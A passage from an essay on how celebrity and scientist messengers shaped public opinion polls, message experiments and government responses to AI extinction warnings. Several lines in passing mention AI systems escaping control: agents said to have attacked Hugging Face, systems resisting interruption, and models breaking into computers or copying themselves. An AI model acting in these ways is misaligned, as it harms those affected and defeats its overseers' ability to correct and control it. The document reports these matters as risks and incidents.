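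One explanation is that newspapers favor novelty. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about extinction for more than two years, so another signature from either was less surprising than one from Harry or Meghan, who were not known for their views on superintelligence. Novelty would also help explain the coverage of Hawking in 2014 and of Hinton in 2023. It does not explain why Musk led the headlines about the pause letter, since he had been saying much the same for nearly nine years. Fame fits that case better, and it also fits 2014 and 2025.

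On this evidence, when a very famous person backed a warning, headlines usually led with that person's name, whatever their expertise, so the press did not simply move from celebrities to scientists. The clearest exception is the Statement on AI Risk, when the press hardly noticed Gates's signature. Hinton's departure from Google was different because he was the only person in the story, so no better-known name could take the headline.

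The coverage in 2025 can hardly have surprised the institute's organisers, who had watched Musk's name overshadow Bengio's two years before. Inviting both groups makes sense if celebrities bring readers to a statement and scientists give them a reason to take it seriously. The risk is that someone who sees only the headline learns about the celebrities but not the scientists, which is roughly what happened to readers of The Independent in 2014.

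## Opinion polls and experiments on the messenger

Headlines show which names reached the public, but not whether the public believed them. Few pollsters asked about belief directly. Most asked how worried people were about AI, and their polls only happened to fall before or after a warning, so a change between two polls has several possible causes. Experiments can separate those causes because the researchers decide who reads what. Several teams have run experiments relevant to AI warnings, but none settles the question.

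### One question, eight years apart

Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, two months after Gates's answer on Reddit, and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Forty-four per cent were very or somewhat worried, and 55 per cent were not. Monmouth University (2023) put the same question to 805 adults from 26 to 30 January 2023 and found that 55 per cent were worried and 44 per cent were not. The share who were very worried had risen from 16 to 25 per cent.

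The rise is probably real. Given the two samples' margins of error, a gap of up to about seven points could be chance, and this one was 11. Neither Hinton nor the pause letter can have caused it, because Hinton was still at Google and the letter was two months away. Most Americans were already worried that AI could threaten human survival before any of the 2023 warnings.

ChatGPT had been available for two months when Monmouth ran its 2023 poll, and 60 per cent of respondents had heard of products like it. Monmouth's other questions on AI's effects got nearly the same answers as in 2015. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good went from 42 to 41 per cent, and the share who thought it would hurt jobs went from 72 to 73. Musk's repeated warnings over those eight years could explain why only the fear about survival grew. ChatGPT could also explain it, because a program that writes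 essays makes a thinking machine easier to imagine. The polls can't separate the two effects.

In 2015, 44 per cent of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were worried, compared with 47 per cent of those who had heard nothing. This is mild evidence that Hawking and Musk did not frighten the people they reached, since their warnings should have made those who followed the news more worried. However, only about 120 people in the sample had heard a lot, and they had probably also read the critics' reassurances. They were also more likely to be college graduates, and only 28 per cent of graduates were worried, compared with 54 per cent of people with no more than a high school education.

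Nobody seems to have asked this question before Hawking's article appeared, so it is unclear whether the 44 per cent partly reflects the 2014–2015 warnings. The closest earlier baseline is a different question, asked in 1987, when 20 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. By 2015 only 11 per cent did, but too much else happened in those 28 years to attribute the drop to remarks made in 2014.

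### Before and after Hinton left Google

The pollster YouGov asked 20,810 American adults in early April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Some people objected that earlier questions had primed respondents, including one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore repeated the poll with 1,000 people from 7 to 11 April, changing the order of the questions and adding an option to call such an outcome impossible. The result was again 46 per cent.

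This result can't be compared with Monmouth's 55 per cent to show that concern fell in the week or two after the pause letter, because the two polls found opposite age patterns. In Monmouth's January poll, older people were the most worried (61 per cent of those aged 55 and over, against 46 per cent of those under 35). In YouGov's April poll, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned but only 30 per cent of those 65 and over. Old and young Americans did not swap opinions in ten weeks. The polls asked different questions and sampled people differently. Monmouth interviewed a random sample by telephone, while YouGov used an online panel that people choose to join. Only polls by the same pollster with the same question can show a trend.

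Two surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, come closest to a before-and-after test of the 2023 warnings. The group surveyed 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, before Hinton's resignation, Bengio's essay and the Statement on AI Risk, and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, after all three. The share who did not worry at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives fell from 27 to 24 per cent, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21 to 24. Rethink Priorities estimated that a random American in June had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than a random American in April, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

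This is good evidence against a large, quick effect on everyday worry. It is weaker evidence about belief, because a person can think Hinton is right about the next 20 years without worrying about it day to day. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction both times but changed the answer format, so the results aren't comparable. Five weeks may also be too short for a warning to reach people who rarely read the news.

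The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns for public awareness of such risks, has tracked opinion over a longer period. It asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years and counts how many name AI without being prompted. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) gives the four results so far, which appear below with the other repeated questions.

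| Question | Before Hinton left Google | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten human existence (Monmouth University) | 44% (2015), 55% (January 2023) | No figure |
| Not at all worried about AI in daily life (Rethink Priorities) | 27% (April 2023) | 24% (June 2023) |
| Names AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction (Otto) | 7% (December 2022), 12% (April 2023) | 15% (April 2024), 24% (latest survey) |

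The share naming AI rose five points in the four months after ChatGPT's release and three points in the following year, which included Hinton's resignation and the Statement on AI Risk. With about 300 people in each survey, a three-point gap could easily be chance. The biggest rise came after April 2024, when the warnings from Hinton and Bengio were no longer new. Otto calls the method rough because some respondents clearly didn't take the questions seriously, but carelessness that stayed constant should affect all four surveys about equally.

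None of these series shows a jump that coincides with Hinton's warning. A slow effect is still possible. Otto's question measures what comes to mind, so it would be well suited to detecting a messenger whose influence worked through years of repetition.

### Agreeing with the Statement on AI Risk

Several pollsters have shown people the text of the Statement on AI Risk and asked whether they agree. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. The institute, which commissioned the poll from YouGov, was founded to advocate caution about AI. Its press release gives the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83 per cent in one place and 86 per cent in another.

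Other pollsters got lower figures. Rethink Priorities found 59 per cent agreement and 26 per cent disagreement among American adults in June 2023. Public First, a British research company, found 48 per cent agreement in the United Kingdom. In a UK government survey of several countries, agreement ranged from 40 per cent in Germany to 56 per cent in South Korea. Seventy per cent is therefore a high estimate for one country's voters, and about half is a better guess for rich countries in general.

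Agreeing takes no effort, and the question puts AI next to two dangers that people already take seriously. In YouGov's second April poll, 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general, but 66 per cent were concerned about extinction caused by nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about extinction from one cause should be at least as worried about extinction in general, and they show how much a prompt can affect responses. AI came fifth of the nine causes on YouGov's list, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. In its overview of American polls, AI Impacts reports that fewer than 1 per cent of people call AI the most important political issue.

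People's numerical estimates are also hard to summarise. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 per cent, the median was 15 per cent and the most common was about 1 per cent. The median was three times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave that autumn for extinction or a similarly bad outcome, though the researchers' question did not specify 2100. The public may therefore have been more pessimistic than the scientists who were meant to warn it.

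More recent polls have mostly asked about risk in general. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults. Forty-nine per cent thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but 24 per cent thought it that risky for themselves. Seventy per cent expected harmful unintended consequences. These figures could reflect fear of extinction, unemployment or fake videos, so they can't extend Monmouth's series.

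### Whom people trust about AI

The polls above measure worry about AI, not trust in the people who warn about it. The fullest evidence on trust comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*. They surveyed a national panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025 and compared their views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on five scales: credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society.

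AI scientists came last because people saw them as less prudent, and specifically because they believed that AI science is causing unintended consequences. People can think that AI scientists are building something they can't control and still think that they know their subject and tell the truth. The ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a warning from Hinton would carry less weight than one from a climate scientist.

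Hinton and Bengio were saying much the same about their own field. A public that already thinks AI scientists are careless may find it easy to believe one who admits it. The low rating would then help scientists who give warnings and hurt those who offer reassurance, such as LeCun. Walter and colleagues did not test this, and they asked about AI scientists as a group, so respondents may have been thinking of engineers at technology companies.

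The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that the ratings did not improve significantly from 2024 to 2025, even though more people were using AI. Political ideology and choice of news media predicted opinions of climate science much better than opinions of AI science. Scientists who warn about AI can therefore expect both Democrats and Republicans to listen, whereas climate scientists can't. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

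In the same poll, 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. But that is a judgment about power, and someone who wouldn't let Sam Altman write the rules might still believe him when he says his product is dangerous. No published poll appears to have asked the same people how far they would believe Musk, another company head and an academic researcher about AI risk.

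Eom and colleagues provide an indirect check on whether trust in science makes people worry about AI. They sorted respondents by how much authority they give science, combining trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and confidence that science benefits society. Forty-eight per cent of the most deferential group thought AI very or extremely risky for society, against 53 per cent of the least deferential and 44 per cent of those in between. If the public had absorbed the scientists' warnings through respect for scientists, the most deferential group should have been the most worried. Seventy-five per cent of that group supported AI research, compared with half of the least deferential. The measure could be hiding an effect of the warnings, however, because it includes confidence that science is beneficial, which should make people less worried about any technology.

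### Hawking, Musk, Russell and Hinton on screen

Two small studies by the Existential Risk Observatory come closest to comparing named messengers. In the first, 500 American and Dutch adults, recruited through the paid-survey website Prolific, were divided into ten groups of 50, and each person watched or read one real news item about AI and extinction. Before and after, participants listed possible causes of human extinction and estimated the chance that AI would cause it within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. The share of people who moved AI up their list, or added it, ranged from 26 to 64 per cent depending on the item.

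The items from December 2022 included an interview with Musk and two reports about Hawking. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items, several of which featured AI researchers. These were the results for five of them:

| Item | People who ranked AI higher afterwards | Rise in average estimate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Russell on CNN | 48% | 9 points |
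| Gary Marcus on CNBC | 48% | 9 points |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time | 48% | 11 points |
| The Economist on AI "going rogue" | 52% | 8 points |
| Fox News article on the AI "godfather" | About 30% | 4 points |

The "godfather" was Hinton, and his article was among the least effective in the test. Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has no academic post, moved estimates the most. A CNN clip about Hawking in the first round raised awareness more than Russell's CNN interview did in the second. Taken at face value, these results mean that Hawking was more persuasive than Russell, a leading AI researcher, and that Hinton was less persuasive than nearly everyone else.

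The results are too weak for that. With 50 people per item, each percentage in the middle column could be off by about 14 points. The items also differed in length, outlet and argument. The Observatory prefers to explain the Fox article's result by trust in the outlet, since 55 per cent of the article's readers trusted Fox News to some degree, while more than 80 per cent trusted CNN, CNBC, Time or The Economist. But a Fox video raised the average estimate by about eight points, as much as The Economist did. When the study came out, one reader credited the Hawking clip's success to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another replied that the writer James Barrat, who appears in the clip, is an excellent speaker.

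Participants read the Fox article in April 2023, before they could have known that Hinton would leave Google. They saw a famous nickname and a quotation saying that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". The test therefore could not measure the effect of his resignation, which gave people a reason to trust him.

Neither study had a control group. People who watch a video about extinction and then answer the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to see, and some will answer accordingly. This inflates all the figures, although it should affect the results for Hawking's and Russell's clips about equally.

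### What expert opinion did to people's estimates

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test of arguments with no famous names attached. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again. The average first answer was 24 per cent and the median was 11 per cent. After reading, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points.

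The argument from expert opinion did worst, and people who read it tended to lower their estimates. AI Impacts found this interesting because advocates constantly use that argument in public. The result seems to count against the hope that scientists would persuade where celebrities had not.

The argument, as given in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that the people best placed to judge include AI researchers and forecasting experts, and that the median members of these groups often put the risk at, for example, 0.4 to 5 per cent. A reader whose own guess is 11 per cent should lower it if she trusts these experts. The experiment may instead have shown that people defer to experts who are less worried than they are.

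Quoting the typical AI researcher's estimate of the risk can reassure people, because it is lower than the typical member of the public's. Quoting an individual researcher whose estimate is well above the public's could alarm them. AI Impacts named nobody, so its result doesn't show how readers would respond to Hinton.

The test is also noisy. The 500 participants were split among eleven arguments, so about 45 people read each one. AI Impacts included a dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and participants found it more compelling than most of the real ones. One person rated an argument's persuasiveness four out of five, then lowered their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. In an earlier round, where each argument came with counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. AI Impacts calls the survey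 small and scrappy.

YouGov's second poll of April 2023 was a cleaner test of whether citing prominent supporters changes opinion, though it asked about policy rather than extinction. It randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57 per cent when the question didn't mention who wanted a pause, 61 per cent when it said that more than 1,000 "technology leaders" had signed a letter citing "profound risks", and 60 per cent when it also mentioned critics of the letter.

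With roughly 330 people per version, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance, but an effect of ten points would also be hard to rule out. The leaders' endorsement was presented together with their reason, so even a clear difference could have been due to either. Support had been 69 per cent in the first poll, which used identical wording. The preceding questions and the exact population had changed since then, and those changes made at least as much difference as the thousand signatories.

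### A scientist or a journalist

The best-designed experiment on messengers and AI is about AI's effect on the environment. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) preregistered their hypotheses and randomly assigned 2,142 people, a sample representative of the United States, to five groups. Two groups read that AI would help the environment, for example by making buildings more efficient, and two read that it would harm the environment by using huge amounts of energy. In each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist. The fifth group read nothing.

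Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment on a scale from −100 to 100. The good news raised the average rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news. The bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The source therefore made almost no difference compared with the content.

Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the messenger had a statistically significant effect only on people's preference for a fridge with AI in it. That result is probably due to chance, since about one comparison in 20 will meet the usual threshold for significance by chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Hafner and others, in which four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness had no effect on people's choice of heating.

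This counts against the idea that the change of messenger mattered, but three things limit it. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so readers in both groups could credit the information to science. The texts contained facts, while most people who heard about extinction risk got only a claim with a name attached, and a name should matter more when readers have nothing else to judge by. Finally, the scientist and the journalist were anonymous, so the result may not apply to well-known figures such as Hinton and Musk.

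### Company heads and a real incident

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests of messages about AI risk with focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how much they liked what they heard. The first round, on 28 and 29 July, included an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies building the technology, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

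For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, the firm replaced the three men with an account of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what people had seen as conjecture had become reality.

If that is right, an event can persuade people, or at least conservatives, when a messenger can't. That would also fit the polls, where the clearest rise followed the release of a product. But Engagious doesn't give the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes might have helped. The test also compares only company heads with an incident, because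 the participants heard no warning from a scientist such as Hinton.

It is still odd that Musk helped so little with conservatives, given his support for Donald Trump. He was one of three people named, and the focus groups may have reacted to the other two or objected, as critics have, that all three make money from AI.

In the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. Any messenger who talks about extinction therefore starts with a subject that moves people less than the other themes would.

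### An hour at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured how people respond to a longer argument about AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

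Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies go largely unhindered, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Of the 15 who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

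The audience for Soares's evening talk at Harvard on why everyone will die was not representative of the general public. Before he spoke, 93 per cent agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, whereas 70 per cent of voters had agreed in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The study had no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought Soares wanted, although the audience poll was anonymous. Soares also co-authored the study.

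Even so, newcomers moved by 12 points on average after hearing Soares, who is neither a celebrity nor a much-cited scientist. They had an hour of reasons and replies, while the participants in AI Impacts' test, who moved by about one point, had a few sentences. Either hearing more of the arguments persuades people, or hearing a live speaker does. The experts' reaction fits the first explanation, because they already knew the arguments and had little to learn from hearing them again.

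### The trial nobody seems to have run

No published trial appears to give people the same claim about extinction under different names, such as Hinton's and Musk's. It would not be hard to do. Researchers would need one sentence that several famous people could honestly stand behind, for example "AI could one day threaten the survival of humanity". Hawking, Musk, Altman and Hinton have all said or signed something close to that, so nobody would have to deceive the participants. A random draw would put each person in one of eight groups:

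1. People who read nothing.
2. People who read the sentence with no name attached.
3. People who read it as a warning from Hawking.
4. People who read it as a warning from Musk.
5. People who read it as a warning from Altman.
6. People who read it as a warning from Hinton, with no description of him.
7. People who read it as a warning from Hinton, with a line about his prize for AI research.
8. People who read it as a warning from Hinton, with a line about leaving Google to speak freely.

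The last three groups are included because many people have never heard of Hinton, and because the prize bears on his expertise and the resignation on his trustworthiness. If only the line about Google makes people more worried, Hinton's resignation did more for his warning than his research did. If the prize works just as well, the objection that Hawking and Musk were outsiders probably reduced their influence a good deal.

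Everyone would then answer Monmouth's question about the threat to human existence, so that researchers could compare the results with the figures for 2015 and 2023. They would answer it only once in that session, because people who have just given one answer tend to stick to it. They would also rate the speaker's knowledge and honesty. Researchers should ask again about four weeks later, because the advantage of a trusted source had vanished by then in Hovland and Weiss's experiment.

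A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group, or nearly 13,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. That is many more than Brodeur and colleagues recruited, but fewer than the 20,810 YouGov questioned in April 2023. Doubling the trial's sample would allow a second comparison, in which half of the participants also read a paragraph of reasons, such as Hinton's argument about copies that share what they learn. If the name mattered only to people who read no reasons, that would explain why Brodeur and colleagues found no effect of the messenger.

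Even a perfectly designed trial that varied who delivers the warning would measure how much each name influences people today. Musk's reputation has changed since 2014, and most participants would already have used a chatbot. It would have been better to run the trial in 2015, with one group reading a warning from Hawking and another reading one from Russell.

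## How governments responded

In 2016 and again in 2023, officials considered the claim that people might lose control of AI. They usually gave reasons for what they did, and sometimes named the people who had raised the matter with them. Those statements are evidence of why they acted, but politicians can choose whom to credit, and a warning that came shortly before a policy may not have influenced it.

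### The White House in 2016

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a House of Commons committee each published a report on AI. Wired put its interview with Barack Obama online the same day, according to MIT News. The reports and the interview came almost two and a half years after Hawking's article in The Independent.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the US National Science and Technology Council, gave superintelligence about half a page. It described how machines might design ever better machines until humans lost control or went extinct. It called this a long-standing subject of science fiction and added that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had highlighted the fear, without naming the leaders. The description fits Musk and Gates but not the scientists Hawking and Russell, although the report had cited Russell's textbook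 two pages earlier for its classification of AI systems.

According to the next paragraph, "many researchers" hold a more positive view, in which AI systems become helpers and teammates. A reader would have concluded that businessmen were afraid of AI but scientists were not.

The officials concluded that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", for two reasons. First, they thought general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away, and they said that private-sector experts agreed. Second, they thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund some research on the longer term.

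The second argument is good when the choice is between more safety research and less. It doesn't support a measure like the halt proposed in the pause letter, which makes sense only if the fears are at least partly justified. Nobody prominent was asking for such a measure in 2016, so the officials could take the warnings seriously while giving up almost nothing.

The officials were less careful about dates. The letter at the front calls it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, by 2036. Yet the officials cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Both can be true only if the researchers expected nearly all the progress to come between 2036 and 2040. The survey's figures match those of Müller and Bostrom, but the officials used only the dates. They left out the researchers'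 average estimate of 18 per cent for existential catastrophe, which would have undermined their contrast between worried businessmen and hopeful researchers.

Before writing the report, the White House asked for public comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) contains extracts from some of them. The AAAI wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as described by Bostrom and promoted by "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines". The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional society, complained that the media featured "the opinions of celebrity non-experts". Two societies of AI specialists had therefore objected to the influence of outsiders a year before Calo gave policymakers similar advice.

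The officials' contrast between industry leaders and researchers resembles the AAAI's, but they may not have taken it from there, since the same objection had been in the newspapers for nearly two years. Other respondents dismissed the fears without mentioning the warners' professions. The US Chamber of Commerce said the fears depended on machines becoming sentient, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs".

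The researchers who worried about superintelligence did better when they wrote about technical problems. Bostrom's institute suggested four topics that the government could fund, including how to stop a learning system from resisting interruption. The White House report discusses *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on such questions by researchers at Google and elsewhere, and cites one of MIRI's papers. MIRI had more reason than most to resent the report's half-page on superintelligence, but it called the result "very promising". Despite its scepticism, the AAAI also wanted money for a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

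### What Obama said about Musk

In the Wired interview, as reproduced by Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the magazine's editor mentioned Musk's and Bostrom's concerns and asked Obama how to think about them. Obama replied that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he added that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk", and that it would be prudent to look for benchmarks showing that general intelligence was on the way. He thought that if it came in three or five decades, later generations would see it coming and deal with it.

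Obama's interview is the clearest evidence that a celebrity's warning reached the top of a government. Musk could talk to the president, who remembered what he had said. The interview also suggests that the warning had little effect, because Obama treated the problem as one for his grandchildren. He said in the same interview that most people were worrying about their jobs, not the singularity, according to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*.

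### Westminster in 2016 and 2018

In *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted that people disagreed about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. It then quoted "Professor Stephen Hawking and others" on the danger of dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. The committee cited the Huffington Post's version of the article rather than The Independent's, and named Hawking's co-authors, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, only in the footnote.

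That sentence is in the introduction, and the committee's conclusions do not return to it. After 67 written submissions and evidence from 12 witnesses, the MPs wanted work on bias, privacy, accountability and machines that can explain their decisions, but thought it too soon for sector-wide rules. Their interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to Wired-GOV's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

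The committee paid much more attention to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute whom few voters would have recognised. The MPs quoted him on why nobody fully understood how a DeepMind program had beaten the world's best Go player, on the privacy of patients' data, and on who should govern AI. His institute, Rees's centre at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute had jointly suggested a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, and the MPs recommended a standing commission on AI. Nesta, an innovation charity, had proposed something similar, so the idea didn't come only from the institutes, but they probably influenced the recommendations more than Hawking did.

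The House of Lords went further in setting superintelligence aside. In June 2017 it had appointed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee wrote in the summary of its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members had discussed superintelligent machines, but believed the real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The committee sent the report to the printer on 13 March 2018, the day before Hawking died. When it came out in April, Parliament announced it under the headline *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018).

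The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, replied to the Lords' report by asking what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines, and answered with Hawking, Musk and Gates "for starters". It mentioned afterwards that a dozen AI experts had signed something similar. Putting the famous names first was odd, because the peers already knew of all three men and were unlikely to change their minds on hearing them named. The Society for Computers and Law's *AI* introduced the same report by quoting Musk and Hawking as pessimists, and the former chief technology officer of Microsoft and the head of Google as optimists. By 2018 the celebrities' warnings had become background material in an article on another subject.

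The White House gave timing as a main reason for this, so a better-qualified messenger might not have helped. Russell also thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, but he took that as a reason to start work early, while Obama took it as a reason to wait. Russell's expertise in AI could not settle which of them was right.

### Spring 2023, before and after Hinton

Several governments had begun to act on AI before Hinton left Google. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. On 29 March, as newspapers reported the pause letter, the British government published a plan for light regulation that mentioned existential risk from general AI only as an example of an unlikely but high-impact risk. On 24 April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. A week earlier, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working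 on the EU's AI Act had called for a world summit on powerful AI. They agreed with the pause letter's core message but found parts of it alarmist.

The New York Times reported Hinton's departure on 1 May. Three days later Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. His departure probably did not prompt the meeting, since four chief executives rarely come to Washington at three days' notice, and the subject was their products. On 20 May the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, set up talks on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The technology had become a political subject by then, and officials did not need scientists to draw their attention to it.

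In London, too, company heads reached the government before the scientists did. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Hinton had given his warning more than three weeks earlier, so Sunak had probably heard of it, but the people he met ran the companies. When the Statement on AI Risk came out on 30 May, Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Asked about the statement, the White House press secretary said only that AI was a powerful technology whose risks needed to be mitigated.

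In early June Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's advisers, was reported as saying that AI might be powerful enough within two years to kill many people. Nerlich found the remark in many newspapers. Clifford was a technology investor, not an AI researcher, and he complained that the headlines had left out his caveats. Critics in 2015 would have recognised the problem of headlines simplifying an outsider's warning, but Clifford differed from the earlier outsiders in that he worked for the prime minister.

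On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety. His office justified it by saying that dozens of leading experts had warned the week before, in the Statement on AI Risk, that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The statement may have prompted the summit, or it may only have helped justify a plan already under way, since the European parliamentarians had suggested a summit in April and Sunak had been discussing AI with other leaders in May.

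### "Leading experts"

Other leaders used the statement in the same way. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said on 12 June that the loudest warnings about generative AI came from the developers who had designed it, and that the world must take these scientists and experts seriously. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual speech to the European Parliament and credited it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts. Sunak quoted it at the Royal Society on 26 October and credited it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts.

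All three passages cite a group, and none singles out Hinton or Bengio. The group also included company heads, so its authority came partly from people with products to sell. In 2016 the White House had called such people "industry leaders" and contrasted them with the researchers. In 2023 the same kind of people counted as experts because they had signed alongside professors. The two scientists' fame in the field probably mattered most because it let politicians quote the warning without having to defend the person who gave it.

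But quoting the statement committed no one to much. Sunak told his audience that this was not a risk to lose sleep over, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that he would not rush to regulate. Von der Leyen used the statement to promote an international panel on AI, like the one on climate change, and the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, over two years before Hinton resigned.

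### One senator, two hearings

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired two hearings of a Senate subcommittee ten weeks apart. He opened the first, on 16 May, by playing a recording of a speech that ChatGPT had written and a program had spoken in his voice. He quoted to Altman, one of the witnesses, Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

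Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified at the second hearing, on 25 July. Bengio estimated that human-level AI was a few years or decades away. He told the senators that governments could act on all four things the danger depended on: who could use a system, how well its goals matched people's, how capable it was, and how much it could do in the world. Amodei gave the most specific forecast, that AI might help many more people make biological weapons within two or three years. Russell asked for an off switch that must operate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself, and for the power to withdraw products that broke the rules. He wanted these measures to go beyond the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House the previous Friday.

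This time Blumenthal took extinction literally. He thanked the three witnesses for their objective accounts of the dangers and said that many other experts had also mentioned an existential threat. Hearing from two scientists, where he had earlier heard from a company head, may have contributed to this change, but there are other possible causes. The Statement on AI Risk had come out between the hearings, and Blumenthal had had ten more weeks to read about the subject. The contrast between the witnesses was also incomplete, because the third witness, Amodei, was himself a company head.

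In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a licensing body for the most advanced models, much as the scientists had wanted, but Congress did not enact the proposal.

### Biden's order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required companies to tell the government about training runs above a very high threshold of computing power and to share the results of safety tests. The order listed a model's possible ability to evade human control among the dangers. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had become worried after meeting scientists, seeing fake images of himself and hearing about cloned voices. Researchers had complained in 2015 that the public got its fears of AI from the Terminator, but Reed said a film had also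 added to Biden's worries. At Camp David, the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine.

Two days later Britain opened its summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. The signatories also mentioned the problems of controlling AI and matching it to human intentions, but they did not mention extinction or credit any scientist. This was still a big change from the half-page of 2016, because governments now stated the fear as their own view instead of attributing it to other people.

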